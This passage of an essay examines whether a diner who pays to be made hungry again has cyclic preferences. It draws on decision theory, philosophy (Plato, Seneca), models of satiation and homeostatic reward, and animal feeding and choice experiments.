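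I don't think Levy's objection would help someone whose cycle had only two members. Hungry and full are only one pair, so there is no larger choice in which the diner could see things differently. If he strictly preferred each state to the other at nine o'clock, he could toss a coin, but he would be unhappy with either result. In fact he says at once that he would like to be hungry, because he has another dinner coming.

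### Utility over changes

Tyre had a different way to give the diner a utility function. He argued that people seem to get utility from changes in the world, not from states of it, which he took to be one of the main claims of prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people actually choose. If so, we could assign numbers to changes, with one number for becoming full and another for becoming hungry.

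This helps because dinner happens between the two states. Nostalgebraist notes that going round a cycle would be harmless if only the states mattered. Because money matters too, he pictures the money pump as a corkscrew, in which the victim has less money each time he returns to A. The diner also has less money after each turn, but he has eaten a dinner.

Write v(X→Y) for the value of changing from X to Y, in dollars. We want to know when these values tell us something that a utility function over states could not. They tell us nothing new if we can find numbers u for the states such that, for every X and Y,

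v(X→Y) = u(Y) − u(X).

We can find such numbers exactly when every round trip adds up to zero.

One direction is easy. Suppose the numbers exist, and go from X to Y to Z and back to X. The total is

[u(Y) − u(X)] + [u(Z) − u(Y)] + [u(X) − u(Z)] = 0,

because the numbers cancel, as they did for the three pizza toppings. The same thing happens on a round trip of any length.

For the other direction, suppose that every round trip adds up to zero, including the trivial one of staying where you are. (Suppose also that we have a value for the change between any two states.) Choose any state S as a starting point, and define u(X) as v(S→X), the value of getting to X from S. Now take any two states X and Y:

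1. The round trip S→Y→S adds up to zero, so v(Y→S) = −v(S→Y) = −u(Y).
2. The round trip S→X→Y→S adds up to zero, so u(X) + v(X→Y) − u(Y) = 0.
3. Therefore v(X→Y) = u(Y) − u(X), as required.

If we had started from a different state, all the numbers would have moved up or down by the same amount, which makes no difference to any change.

Now suppose that going from hungry to full is worth $50 to the diner. Everything depends on what going back is worth.

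| Value of full → hungry | Value of one round trip | After paying $30 for dinner and reset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −$50 | $0 | −$30 |
| $0 | $50 | $20 |

In the first row, being full is worth $50 more to the diner than being hungry. The reset takes away everything dinner gave him, so he should pay to avoid it. In the second row, dinner gives him something that the reset does not take away. No utility function over the two states can produce the second row's values, because u(full) would have to be 50 more than u(hungry) and also equal to it. Since the diner is glad to pay for the reset, the second row describes him better.

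The pizza customer could also appeal to utility over changes. So far we have assumed that he values a swap only for the slice it will bring him. But he could tell us that he values the swap itself, at two cents each time. A round trip of three swaps would then be worth six cents to him and cost him three, which makes it look like a good deal. As before, we would need a reason to believe him other than the fact that he keeps swapping.

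A comment on *Inferring utility functions*, another forum post, mentions a more general result called the Hodge decomposition. Whatever values we put on a set of changes, we can split them, in only one way, into a part that comes from a utility function over states and a part that purely goes round in circles. With two cents on each swap, the pizza customer's values are entirely circular. If we treat dinner and the reset as separate arrows between hungry and full, the diner's values split evenly:

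- the part from states is worth 25 for dinner and −25 for the reset;
- the circular part is worth 25 for each.

These add up to 50 and 0, as they should. But the split doesn't show what he cares about, because it puts fullness $25 above hunger, although we supposed that he wants only the pleasure of eating.

### Cycling among changes

Tyre was not satisfied with his own suggestion because he thought it "just passes the buck one level". He saw no reason in principle why someone who can want to rotate between states could not also want to rotate between changes.

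Suppose the diner enjoys three changes: from hungry to full, from tired to rested, and from bored to amused. After dinner he would rather have a nap than another dinner. After the nap he would rather see a film than have another nap, and after the film he would rather have dinner than see another film. If we read these wants as a ranking of the three changes, we need numbers with

u(nap) > u(dinner), u(film) > u(nap), u(dinner) > u(film),

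and there are none. We could give numbers to pairs instead, so that a nap after dinner counts for more than a second dinner after dinner. But then someone might want to rotate between pairs. The proof doesn't help us to stop, because it works just as well if X, Y and Z are changes, or pairs of changes, or anything else.

Each time a person's preferences seem to cycle, we can assign utility to a longer stretch of events, until we reach a history, which is a complete course of events. Nobody can rotate between histories, because nothing comes after one. If a person likes to alternate between dinners, naps and films, the alternation is already part of the history he prefers.

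This stops Tyre's regress, but cycles are still possible. Someone could prefer one history to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The trader could show what would be wrong with this by selling vouchers for entire evenings: one for a quiet evening at home, one for a single dinner, and one for two dinners with a reset in between. A man who preferred one dinner to none, two to one, and none to two could pay for three swaps before the evening began and end up with the voucher he started with. He couldn't reply that he likes variety, since the vouchers already include all the variety on offer.

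The commenter who described the shirts makes a similar point about people who enjoy going round a cycle. We can ask such a person to choose now whether he will go round it during some future period, and exploit him if his preferences about that are cyclic.

The diner's preferences about evenings are not cyclic. At the prices we used before, a quiet evening gains him nothing, one dinner gains him $30 and two dinners gain him $50. He therefore prefers two dinners to one and one to none, so once he has the voucher for two, he has no reason to trade it for either alternative.

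### Can anyone choose between histories?

The same commenter says that, strictly speaking, preferences should be about complete ways the world could be, including its entire past and future. Preferences about anything less detailed are useful approximations. On this view, a person who happily pays to cycle through the same states forever just prefers an unusual history, and his preferences don't violate orthodox decision theory.

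Nostalgebraist did not believe this. If the theory is really about whole histories, he replied, then famous arguments about a series of decisions, including the money pump, should have struck everyone as a misunderstanding from the start, yet many people take them seriously. He also thought such a theory would be useless in practice, because he will never face a choice between two complete accounts of the rest of his life. If he did, he would find it very hard, because he has no ready-made preferences about entire lives. He would have to work them out from his preferences about the things that happened in them, which he uses anyway.

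His last objection is that the theory would have almost no content. If "A" stands for an entire history, we can't see what happens inside it. A person might want completely different things from one moment to the next, for no reason, and as long as he ranked his histories consistently, nobody could find fault with him. (A utility function over histories can in fact fit any behavior whatever.)

The commenter answered that no one has to think about every detail. You probably don't care what state the universe was in five billion years ago, so histories that differ only in that have the same utility for you, and you can treat them as one. You are then choosing between probabilities of large groups of histories. This works for a series of decisions too, because each decision affects which histories can still happen. The man with the shirts cares only about which color he wears on which day in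 a history and how much money he has, and that was enough for us to exploit him.

Another commenter suggested a formula for this. Let E be a group of histories, such as all those in which the diner buys the reset. The utility of E is the average utility of the histories in it, weighted by how likely each one is if E happens:

U(E) = Σ P(h given E) × u(h), adding up over every history h in E.

Suppose at nine o'clock the diner thinks there is a 90% chance that the kitchen will serve him again. If he buys the reset and gets his dinner, he gains $20. If the kitchen turns him away, he loses $10. Buying the reset is therefore worth 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $10 = $17 to him, compared with nothing if he goes home. He should buy it whenever the chance of dinner is better than one in three. He can leave the rest of his life out of the calculation, provided it will go equally well either way.

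So preferences about histories can guide a real choice, though nostalgebraist has a point about where the numbers come from. We got the $20 and the $10 by adding up what happens during the evening. A commenter in Tyre's thread describes a general way of doing this. We slide a small window along a history and judge how good things look through it at each position. The utility of the history is the sum of these judgments, perhaps with some counting more than others.

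At any single moment, the diner's stomach is empty or full, and he feels a certain way. If we judge each moment only by how he feels, the good moments come mostly during dinner, and adding up all the moments gives the value of his evening. This is the one-level-deeper move again, now as a utility function over histories. It also answers the complaint about content, at least for this diner. If he cares only about the feeling and the money, he should be indifferent between two evenings that contain the same amount of each, so we can tell he is being inconsistent if he ranks one above the other.

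Some people care about the order of events, which we can't see by looking at one moment at a time. For example, someone might want his dessert after the main course and be annoyed to get it before.

### Wanting to travel in a circle

Omohundro's taxi rides came up again in a recent LessWrong exchange under a short post by Wei Dai. One participant asked why he couldn't just want to go in a cycle from San Jose to San Francisco to Berkeley and back to San Jose. He said the only argument against it was that it would be wasteful if you wanted to get to a specific place. Someone pointed out that people do make trips like this for fun.

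A third participant replied that enjoying the trip is different from having a cyclic utility function. A person with the cyclic kind would trade unlimited time and money for tickets to these cities and never use them. Utility theory, he said, has nothing against road trips, because a utility function can value different things at different times. (Dai himself asked about cyclic preferences between experiences with which to fill the universe, where it is less obvious that a tour would be any use.)

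The first participant asked how to distinguish an argument against cycles from an assumption that the utility function must take a particular form, such as one that ignores time. The question is fair, though his opponent thought it had either a trivial answer or none. If we assume in advance that a traveler cares only about where he ends up, any round trip is a waste by definition. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an online essay, raises a similar worry. The person in the pump might regard the whole series of trades as worthwhile, so the trader's success shows little if the trader also gets to decide how that person sees the trades.

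We might answer him by returning to the unused tickets. We could sell the traveler a ticket to San Francisco for noon on Saturday, then offer to exchange it, for a fee, with a ticket to Berkeley or San Jose at the same hour. If he enjoys touring the three cities, he will want tickets for different hours and will turn down exchanges that spoil his route. If he pays for one exchange after another until he has his San Francisco ticket back, he hasn't gone anywhere, so he can't have been paying for the pleasures of travel.

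## Pleasure, relief or nourishment: which good lies underneath

So far we have mostly assumed that the diner wants the pleasure of eating. The commenter who proposed the one-level-deeper move also mentioned nutrients, and a person might eat only to stop feeling hungry. An ordinary dinner provides pleasure, relief and nourishment together, so it seldom matters which one he wants unless someone offers him a reset. Becoming hungry again doesn't take away the pleasure he has had, but it may undo the relief or waste the food.

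### The pleasure of eating

A meal is less enjoyable for someone who has just eaten another one. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, describe this with a satiation level y, which earlier meals have built up. If a person at that level eats an amount x, the utility of the meal is

v(y + x) − v(y),

where v is a function that rises more and more slowly. Someone who starts with no satiation gets the full v(x), taking v(0) as 0. Someone who eats nothing gets zero, whatever his satiation.

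In their full model, they also assume that people get used to a level of consumption and judge later consumption against it. They expect this effect to be small for food, citing Adam Smith's remark that the "narrow capacity of the human stomach" limits our desire for it, so we can leave habit out for now.

To keep the arithmetic easy, let v be the square root and let a dinner be 9 units of food:

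- a dinner eaten hungry brings √9 − √0 = 3;
- another dinner straight afterward brings √18 − √9 ≈ 1.24;
- another dinner after a reset brings √9 − √0 = 3.

For a diner who will eat again with or without the reset, the reset is worth 3 − 1.24 = 1.76 units before we subtract its price. Earlier we valued the pleasure of a good dinner at $50, so 3 units are worth $50 and 1.24 units are worth about $20.71. A second dinner on a full stomach would then be worth 71 cents more to him than its $20 price. He should therefore pay up to $29.29 for the reset, slightly less than the $30 we calculated when he couldn't eat again without it.

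Without resets, each further dinner brings less pleasure. Four dinners in a row bring a total of √36 = 6, the same as one dinner four times the size. Four dinners with a reset before each of the last three bring 12. Baucells and Sarin consider the first result realistic, since a slice of cake now and another a few seconds later should be about as good as two slices now.

They don't discuss paid resets, but satiation in their model wears off by itself. A person keeps only a fraction γ of it from one period to the next, so that

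next y = γ(y + x).

Suppose that the diner's satiation halves every hour.

| Hours since first dinner | Satiation left | Pleasure of second dinner | Extra pleasure from a reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 1.24 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.55 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.85 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 2.34 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 2.82 | 0.18 |

By the next morning the reset is almost worthless, so a diner who buys it at nine o'clock is mostly paying to avoid the wait. If he wouldn't mind having his other dinner tomorrow, waiting is a cheaper way to get the same pleasure, and the reset fails the price test. He has a reason to pay if the restaurant is special, or if he wants dinner tomorrow as well.

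So far hunger has only been an absence of satiation. Baucells and Sarin also allow satiation to fall below zero, which they call craving. Their v is steeper there, so food brings a great deal of utility to someone who has gone without it. Their examples are lunch when one is hungry and a shower after a long hike.

Let v(−4) be −4, which makes the curve twice as steep below zero as above it. A dinner of 9 units (on top of what he is used to) now brings

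v(5) − v(−4) = 2.24 + 4 = 6.24,

more than twice the 3 we had before. But he first had to get from 0 to −4 by going without food he was used to, and that cost him 4. Overall he has gained 2.24, which is less than 3. A diner who wants one glorious dinner should skip lunch, while a diner who wants as much pleasure as possible over the day should eat it. Much of the glorious dinner's value also comes from ending the craving.

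### Relief from hunger

Perhaps that is all there is to it, and we enjoy food only because it puts an end to hunger. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward in a similar way, although they measure the body's needs and not how hungry someone feels. In their theory, the body has an ideal state, with the right temperature, the right amount of glucose and so on. If H is its present state, D(H) is the distance from the ideal, which they call drive. Something that changes the body's state by K brings a reward of

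D(H) − D(H + K).

Suppose the diner is 9 units short of food when hungry and 0 units short when full. Dinner then gives him 9 − 0 = 9 units of relief. The reset makes him hungry again, which gives him 0 − 9 = −9 units, and the next dinner only cancels that loss. A full diner who wants only relief and buys both has therefore spent $30 for nothing.

The diner shouldn't accept the reset and the second dinner even as a gift if he has to wait for his food. Keramati and Gutkin assume that animals care less about rewards the later they come. If the second dinner counts for 10% less because it comes after the reset, the two together bring −9 + 0.9 × 9 = −0.9. Keramati and Gutkin predict that an animal offered both a reduction and an increase in its deficit will take the reduction first. A diner who buys a reset in order to eat takes the increase first.

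We can't rescue the reset by changing the shape of D. Keramati and Gutkin want food to be more rewarding to a hungrier animal, since rats work harder for food when they have gone longer without it, and their theory allows D to be the square of the shortfall. Three units of food then bring a reward of 81 − 36 = 45 to someone who is 9 units short, but only 9 to someone who is 3 units short. But the reset now brings −81 and the dinner after it brings 81, because D depends only on the state of the body, so the rewards add up to zero whenever the body returns to the state it started in.

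The squared shortfall shows that food can be better when we are hungry without it being worth paying to be hungry. Whether it is worth paying also depends on whether becoming hungry is bad, and how bad. Baucells and Sarin's basic formula and Keramati and Gutkin's both take the difference between two levels of one function, but in Baucells and Sarin's, nobody loses anything when satiation wears off.

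Keramati and Gutkin compare their theory to a walk over a hill. Someone drops you off at one point and picks you up at another an hour later, and you want to spend as little of that hour as possible high up. The best route is to go down quickly and stay at the bottom until you have to climb to the pickup point. They prove that an animal that seeks as much reward as possible also keeps its body as close as possible to its ideal state, when later rewards and later deviations both count for less. A full diner is already at the bottom of the hill, and the reset would put him back up it.

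Their theory does have a place for pleasure. To explain why people and animals overeat food rich in fat, sugar or salt, they add a term T for tasty food:

D(H) − D(H + K) + T.

T is the same whether or not the animal is hungry. In their simulation, an animal that began 50 units short of food ended up above its ideal level when only the tasty food was available. If T is 5 for the diner's dinner, a reset and another dinner give him −9 + 9 + 5 = 5, and he might sensibly pay for them. Eating again without a reset would give him −9 + 5 = −4, because too much food in the body also counts as a deviation. So the reset is useful to him, but only because he wants something besides relief.

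Gutkin and other researchers have since applied the theory to salt appetite, in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, and to long-term eating habits, in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*.

### Leaky jars

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates and Callicles argue about whether it is better to be full or to be filling up. Callicles thinks a man should let his desires grow as strong as possible and then satisfy them. Socrates asks him to imagine two men who store wine, honey and milk, all hard to come by, in jars. One man has sound jars, and once he has filled them he can stop worrying. The other man's jars leak, so he must keep filling them day and night or suffer extreme distress.

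Callicles is not persuaded. He says that a man with full jars has no more pleasure to look forward to and lives like a stone, and that the pleasant life consists in "the largest possible amount of inflow". Socrates replies that a large inflow needs a large outflow, and calls this the life of a plover, a bird that, according to ancient commentators, excreted while it ate.

In these terms, the diner has sound jars and pays someone to make a hole in them. Socrates cares how full the jars are, so he sees no gain in emptying and refilling them. Callicles values the flow into the jars, so he would presumably pay to have them emptied and filled again.

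The parable is a little unfair to Callicles, because the man with leaky jars has other burdens besides the leaks. He can't stop, he suffers whenever he falls behind, and his supplies are scarce. The diner can go home whenever he likes, and the kitchen has plenty of food. Without the compulsion and the toil, Callicles's preference looks less foolish.

Socrates does better with his next example. He asks whether a man with an itch, who can scratch as much as he likes, could spend his whole life happily scratching. Callicles answers that he could. But hardly anyone would pay $10 for itching powder to enjoy scratching afterward. Scratching feels good, but we seem to value it only as relief from the itch. The diner should refuse the reset if eating is like scratching, but he may have a reason to buy it if eating is more like listening to music, which we can enjoy without feeling any discomfort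 first.

Socrates thinks that hunger and the pleasure of eating occur together. He gets Callicles to agree that hunger is painful, that eating while hungry is pleasant, and that the pain and the pleasure stop at the same time. He argues that good and bad don't behave like this, since nobody can have healthy eyes and diseased eyes at once, or get rid of both conditions at once. He concludes that pleasure can't be the same thing as the good.

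Even if this argument were sound, it wouldn't give the diner a preference cycle. A utility function represents what he wants, and he may want pleasure even if Socrates is right that pleasure isn't the good. The claim about timing matters more for us, because if the pleasure of eating always stops when hunger stops, a full diner can get no pleasure from more food. But with Baucells and Sarin's formula and the numbers we chose, he still gets 1.24 from a second dinner on a full stomach. People who order dessert when they are no longer hungry also seem to get pleasure from it.

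Callicles eventually concedes that some pleasures are better than others, as if he had thought so all along. Socrates then gets him to agree that the good pleasures of eating and drinking are the ones that produce health or strength in the body.

### Nourishment

If the diner eats for his health, we have to ask what the reset does to the food inside him, which the original case doesn't specify. Write N for the nutrients he has taken in today and kept, and suppose that his body can use 12 units a day. The value of his nourishment is then

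w(N) = N up to 12, and 12 for anything more.

A dinner contains 9 units, so the first is worth 9 to him.

Suppose the reset removes the nutrients, so N drops from 9 to 0. Another dinner brings N back to 9, and the diner has paid $30 to regain the nutrients he had before the reset.

Suppose the reset removes only the feeling of fullness. After the second dinner, N is 18, but his body can use only 12, so the second dinner is worth 3 units and a third would be worth nothing. (Real bodies don't have such a sharp limit and store some of the surplus, so a large dinner might replace part of tomorrow's breakfast.) The reset doesn't nourish him. It is useful only if he is too full to eat the 3 units he still needs, and he could get those from a sandwich for much less than $30.

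We can now compare what a full diner would gain from each option, before subtracting prices. The rows use different units, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| What he values | Go home | Eat again at once | Reset, then eat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasure | 0 | 1.24 | 3 |
| Relief | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Nourishment, if the reset removes the nutrients | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Nourishment, if it removes only the feeling of fullness | 0 | 3 | 3 |

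Only the pleasure-seeker does better with the reset than with both alternatives.

The reset that removes the food is more or less what the Stoic philosopher Seneca describes in *To Helvia, on Consolation*, a letter to his mother from exile. He writes of rich Romans that "they vomit that they may eat, and eat that they may vomit", and don't bother to digest banquets they have searched the whole world for. He also complains that people spend a lot of money to stimulate a hunger they could satisfy cheaply.

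Seneca believes that the body needs only food, drink and protection from the cold, and that all desires beyond these are vices. Given that belief, he is right that the banquets are a waste. A Roman who wanted pleasure could reply that the second banquet tasted as good as the first. But Seneca doubts that these people enjoy their food very much. He thinks that delicacies have worn out their stomachs, and that they prize dishes for their rarity rather than their taste. If so, their v is nearly flat, and the banquets are a poor way to get pleasure, too.

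The second half of Seneca's phrase, about eating in order to vomit, is stranger. If someone ate only in order to vomit and vomited only in order to eat, we could keep looking one level deeper and never find anything he wanted for its own sake. Seneca is surely exaggerating, since few people can ever have gone to a banquet in order to vomit afterward. The hungry diner's reasons aren't circular in this way, because he becomes hungry in order to eat and not the reverse.

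### Why sugar stops tasting so good

Experiments can show whether pleasure, relief and nourishment ever occur separately, and what a reset would have to change to make a second dinner as enjoyable as the first, but they can't show what the diner values for its own sake.

In research published in 1971, the physiologist Michel Cabanac asked people to rate how pleasant a sweet solution was. After swallowing glucose syrup, they found the same solution less pleasant. He coined the word "alliesthesia" for this effect, in which a sensation becomes more or less pleasant because the body's condition has changed. In a later paper, which the Ceptual Institute hosts online, he concludes that the pleasure of a taste depends directly on how useful the substance tasted is to the body.

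Bedard (1989) reports that tastes also become less pleasant after food goes straight into the stomach or small intestine without passing through the mouth, so the effect doesn't come simply from getting tired of a taste. A load of glucose makes glucose taste less pleasant but doesn't do the same to salt.

These results support the general form of Baucells and Sarin's formula, in which the pleasure of a meal depends on earlier meals, though a single number for satiation can't explain why sugar makes sweet tastes less pleasant but not salty ones. They also make the reset harder to build, because if sugar in the gut makes the next sweet thing less pleasant, a reset that relieved the diner's bloated stomach but left the sugar there might not restore the full pleasure of dessert.

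Cabanac's conclusion doesn't show that the diner wants nourishment, even if pleasure is the body's way of pointing him toward it. We may enjoy sweet things because sugar was useful to our ancestors, but someone can want sweetness without wanting sugar, as people who buy diet drinks do.

### Food that drains away

Sham feeding gives an animal something very like a free and continuous reset. Researchers fit a rat with a tube that leads from its stomach to the outside. When the tube is open, liquid food drains out soon after the rat swallows it. The rat tastes and swallows as usual, but its stomach doesn't fill and no food reaches its small intestine.

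A normal rat stops eating within ten minutes, grooms for a while and then usually sleeps, according to Gibbs, Young and Smith (1973) in *Cholecystokinin elicits satiety in rats with open gastric fistulas*. Smith and Gibbs (2014) recall in *Gibbs and Smith and CCK Satiation* that when the stomach tube was open, rats that had gone 17 hours without food did not stop eating during a two-hour test. Forsyth (1984) summarizes one of the experiments they cite, by Young and colleagues (1974), as showing that the hungry rat feeds continuously and is never satisfied.

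Smith and Gibbs could end these meals by pumping liquid food directly into the small intestine or by injecting the rats with cholecystokinin, a hormone that the gut releases when food arrives. Either way, the rats behaved as if they had finished a normal meal, although their stomachs weren't full. *Satiety Role of the Small Intestine Examined in Sham-Feeding Rhesus Monkeys* (Gibbs, Maddison and Rolls, 1981) reports a similar result in monkeys. The researchers diverted food from the stomach, the small intestine or both, and the monkeys ate meals of normal size only if food built up in the small intestine.

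Two hours of sham feeding don't show whether the rats were eating for pleasure, relief or nourishment. They got only the taste, but a rat that wanted relief or nourishment would also have kept eating, because it started hungry and the food provided neither.

The rats' behavior in later tests is more informative. *Meal Patterns and Food Choices of Female Rats Fed a Cafeteria-Style Diet* reports that rats drink about a normal amount at their first sham meal and more at later ones. This is some evidence that they like the taste for its own sake. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, an animal uses the taste of food to estimate how much good it will do, and can correct the estimate with experience, so a rat seeking nourishment might be expected to lose interest in food that never nourishes it. But the rats may simply have learned that this food won't fill them up. It is also unclear how much they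 need to learn, because *Gastrointestinal satiety in animals other than man* cites a 1973 experiment by Davis and Campbell in which the first sham meal was already longer than usual.

Keramati and Gutkin describe the reverse experiment, in which some animals got the relief without the taste. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for a drink of water. Then the researchers disconnected the green key and added a yellow one. For one group the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and for the other it sent the same amount straight into the stomach. The animals that could drink soon switched to the yellow key, but the others never did.

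Water in the stomach still relieved their thirst. In further tests that combined the two routes, the animals stopped after receiving a certain total amount of water, whatever the mixture. So thirst determined when they stopped, but they would work for water only if they could taste it. Keramati and Gutkin reconcile this with their theory by supposing that an animal that tastes nothing expects no relief, though a simpler explanation is that the animals wanted to drink.

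### Mice that can't taste sweetness

In 2008 de Araujo and colleagues reported that mice without a working Trpm5 channel, which the tongue needs to detect sweetness, still came to prefer sugar water. This suggests that animals don't value sugar for its taste alone.

*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports a later test of this kind, using sucrose and sucralose, a sweetener without calories. The mice received sucrose on one side of the cage and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Afterwards, two groups of sweet-blind mice showed preferences of 70% and 79% for the sucrose side. A third group, which also lacked certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps to regulate hunger, showed no preference (50%). The numbers are not very precise, and one of the two comparisons with this third group missed the usual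 significance standard of 0.05 (p < 0.099).

Food can also become attractive after a delay even when the animal can taste it. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (2022), normal mice given a choice between an artificial sweetener and a drink containing fat preferred the sweetener at first, but within 48 hours they were drinking almost only the fat.

We shouldn't conclude that the mice wanted calories, because they also switched to fat when the alternative was sugar with just as many calories. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a series of articles from a society of researchers on eating and drinking, describes mice that learned to prefer a flavor because it came with an infusion into the stomach. They learned this with a glucose-like substance that gave them no energy, but not with fructose, which does contain energy. Apparently the gut has sensors for particular nutrients, and researchers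 can trigger them without supplying energy, much as saccharin triggers the tongue's sensors for sweetness. Neither substance would help a diner who wanted nourishment.

Researchers disagree about whether these signals from the gut are rewarding in themselves. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* argues that animals learn to connect a flavor with what happens after they swallow it, and that the flavor then becomes rewarding. It notes that animals generally won't work for food delivered directly into the stomach unless the amount is large. If this is correct, nourishment helps determine what we enjoy, but during the meal we still want the taste. That would fit both Cabanac's work and the thirsty animals. It fits the sweet-blind mice less easily, unless they learned to like some other property of the sucrose, such as its texture.

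What tastes good and what the body needs can also differ over a whole day's eating. *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain* describes female mice that ate a high-fat diet with or without a ball of chocolate.

| Kilocalories per mouse per day | Normal mice | Mice without Trpm5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total with the diet alone | 16 | 13 |
| Total with diet and chocolate | 18 | 13 |
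| Amount from chocolate | 9 | 3 |

The mice without Trpm5 ate some chocolate but cut back on other food to match. Normal mice ate three times as much chocolate and didn't cut back enough to offset it. The normal mice seem to have eaten partly for the taste, like the animals in Keramati and Gutkin's simulation of tasty food. However, the mice without Trpm5 also handled glucose better, so they differed from normal mice in more than their sense of taste.

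None of these animals had the chance to choose a reset. Ghrelin, a hormone that makes animals hungry, may be the closest thing to a reset that removes only the feeling of fullness. In *The Ghrelin Signalling System Is Involved in the Consumption of Sweets*, researchers injected rats with ghrelin ten minutes before giving them a bottle of sugar water. Over the next three hours, the rats consumed more sugar and more food than after an inactive injection. Ghrelin doesn't remove food the animal has already eaten, so it acts only on appetite.

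A diner who wants pleasure would need to know more before buying ghrelin as a reset. The rats ate more, but they may not have enjoyed the food more, and he is paying for a second dinner as good as the first. To find out whether ghrelin restores the pleasure, we could give people the hormone after a large dinner and ask them, as Cabanac did, how pleasant the food tastes.

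## Choice cycles that disappear once hunger is recorded

How much the diner gets of whichever good he is after may depend on how hungry he is, so a record of his choices that leaves out his hunger could easily contain a cycle. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, describe a woman who prefers lamb to ice cream when she sits down to dinner, ice cream to coffee when she finishes, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Nobody would call her irrational, because her state changed between the choices.

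### How pooling produces a cycle

Suppose a man ranks three foods as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | Stew | Bread | Sorbet |
| Full | Sorbet | Stew | Bread |

Both rankings are transitive. Now suppose a researcher offers him each pair of foods 20 times, without asking whether he has eaten.

| Pair | Offers while hungry | Offers while full | Pooled result |
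| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stew or bread | 10 | 10 | Stew, 20 to 0 |
| Bread or sorbet | 15 | 5 | Bread, 15 to 5 |
| Sorbet or stew | 5 | 15 | Sorbet, 15 to 5 |

The researcher concludes that he prefers stew to bread, bread to sorbet, and sorbet to stew. No utility function over the three foods can represent this cycle, but a utility function over combinations of food and hunger can represent his choices, because it can give sorbet a low number when he is hungry and a high one when he is full.

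The cycle appears only because the researcher happened to offer some pairs mostly before meals and others mostly after them. If the man had been hungry for half the offers of every pair, the last two results would have been ties. Two hunger levels cannot produce a majority cycle if the researcher mixes them in the same proportion for every pair, because the majority choice then follows the man's ranking at the more common level, and that ranking is transitive.

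With three levels of hunger, balancing the offers is no longer enough to prevent a cycle. Suppose the man prefers bread to sorbet and sorbet to stew when he is slightly hungry. If a third of the offers of each pair are made at each level, he chooses stew over bread, bread over sorbet, and sorbet over stew, each two thirds of the time. Three voters with these rankings would produce the same cycle by majority vote, a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

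### Starlings with a worse option added

Schuck-Paim and her colleagues worried that researchers were making this mistake with animals. We can tell a person what the options are, but an animal has to learn by trying them, which in most experiments means eating. Different sets of options can therefore leave an animal in different states of hunger before it makes the choice the researcher wants to study.

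Their experiment concerned a choice pattern related to the preference cycle. Adding a third option that is worse than one of the original two should not change which of those two someone prefers. Researchers call this third option a decoy, and several had reported that decoys changed birds' choices.

The experiment used 28 wild-caught starlings. In each trial, a bird pecked a colored key, waited, and received food. The next trial began 60 seconds later.

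| Key | Units of food | Delay | Food per minute, counting the 60-second gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large reward | 5 | 10 seconds | 4.3 |
| Quick reward | 2 | 4 seconds | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 seconds | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 seconds | 0.9 |

The slow decoy is worse than the large reward, and the small decoy is worse than the quick reward. But the slow decoy gives a bird about four times as much food as the small one, so a bird that trains with the slow decoy is better fed.

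The researchers first left out the decoys and gave ten birds free food in the amounts each decoy would have supplied. The birds preferred the large reward more strongly when they had received less free food (p < 0.008), so a difference in feeding could shift the choice without any decoy.

They then trained two groups of six birds with the decoys. They let food intake vary in one group, and those birds again leaned further toward the large reward when they were eating less, though the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06). They gave the other group extra food to make intake equal, and could no longer detect a difference between the two decoys (p = 0.677).

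The birds with unequal intake also seemed to break the rule about worse options. They chose the quick reward more often with a decoy present when the researchers compared two-key choices from training with one decoy to three-key choices from training with the other. The effect disappeared when both sets of choices came from the same training, where the birds had eaten the same amount.

This is good evidence that hunger caused the shift, because the researchers could produce and remove it with food alone. It is weaker evidence that decoys do nothing, since a real effect could easily go undetected in six birds. The researchers also tested decoys, not cycles, and they say they don't expect differences in state to explain every inconsistency in animal choice.

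They suggest the same explanation for an experiment with gray jays, which store food. One group practiced choosing between one raisin and three, placed at the same depth in two tubes. Another group practiced with one raisin in each tube. Both groups then chose between a single raisin near the entrance of one tube and three raisins deeper in another, where a jay is presumably more nervous. The second group chose the three raisins more often, which looked like an irrational effect of the earlier options. But the first group had already collected about 62 raisins and the second only about 25, so three more may have been worth more to the second group. This is plausible, but it remains a guess for the jays because nobody had equalized their stores.

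### Cycles that remain

Recording hunger doesn't always remove the cycles. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, offered six marmosets every possible pair of five foods twice at each of three hunger levels, then counted how often their choices among three foods formed a cycle.

| Condition | Cycles among three foods | Trials in which the monkey ate neither food |
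| --- | --- | --- |
| Sated | 15.8% | 12 of 120 |
| In between | 15.4% | 12 of 120 |
| Hungry | 5.4% | 1 of 120 |

If the monkeys had chosen at random, cycles would have appeared 25% of the time, because three choices between pairs have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles. So even the sated monkeys were fairly consistent, but they had about three times as many cycles as the hungry ones.

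We can't blame pooling across hunger levels here, because Yamada counted the cycles within each level. He also found no significant change in any monkey's ranking of the foods from one level to another. The likeliest explanation is that a sated monkey doesn't care much what it gets, and chooses more carelessly. If so, we need no deeper good to explain the cycles, since a steady ranking with some random error would produce them. (With only six animals, though, modest changes in the rankings would have been hard to detect.)

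### Preferring what you ate when you were hungry

So far this section has considered only the animal's present hunger. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) reviews experiments in which animals chose according to how hungry they had been in the past.

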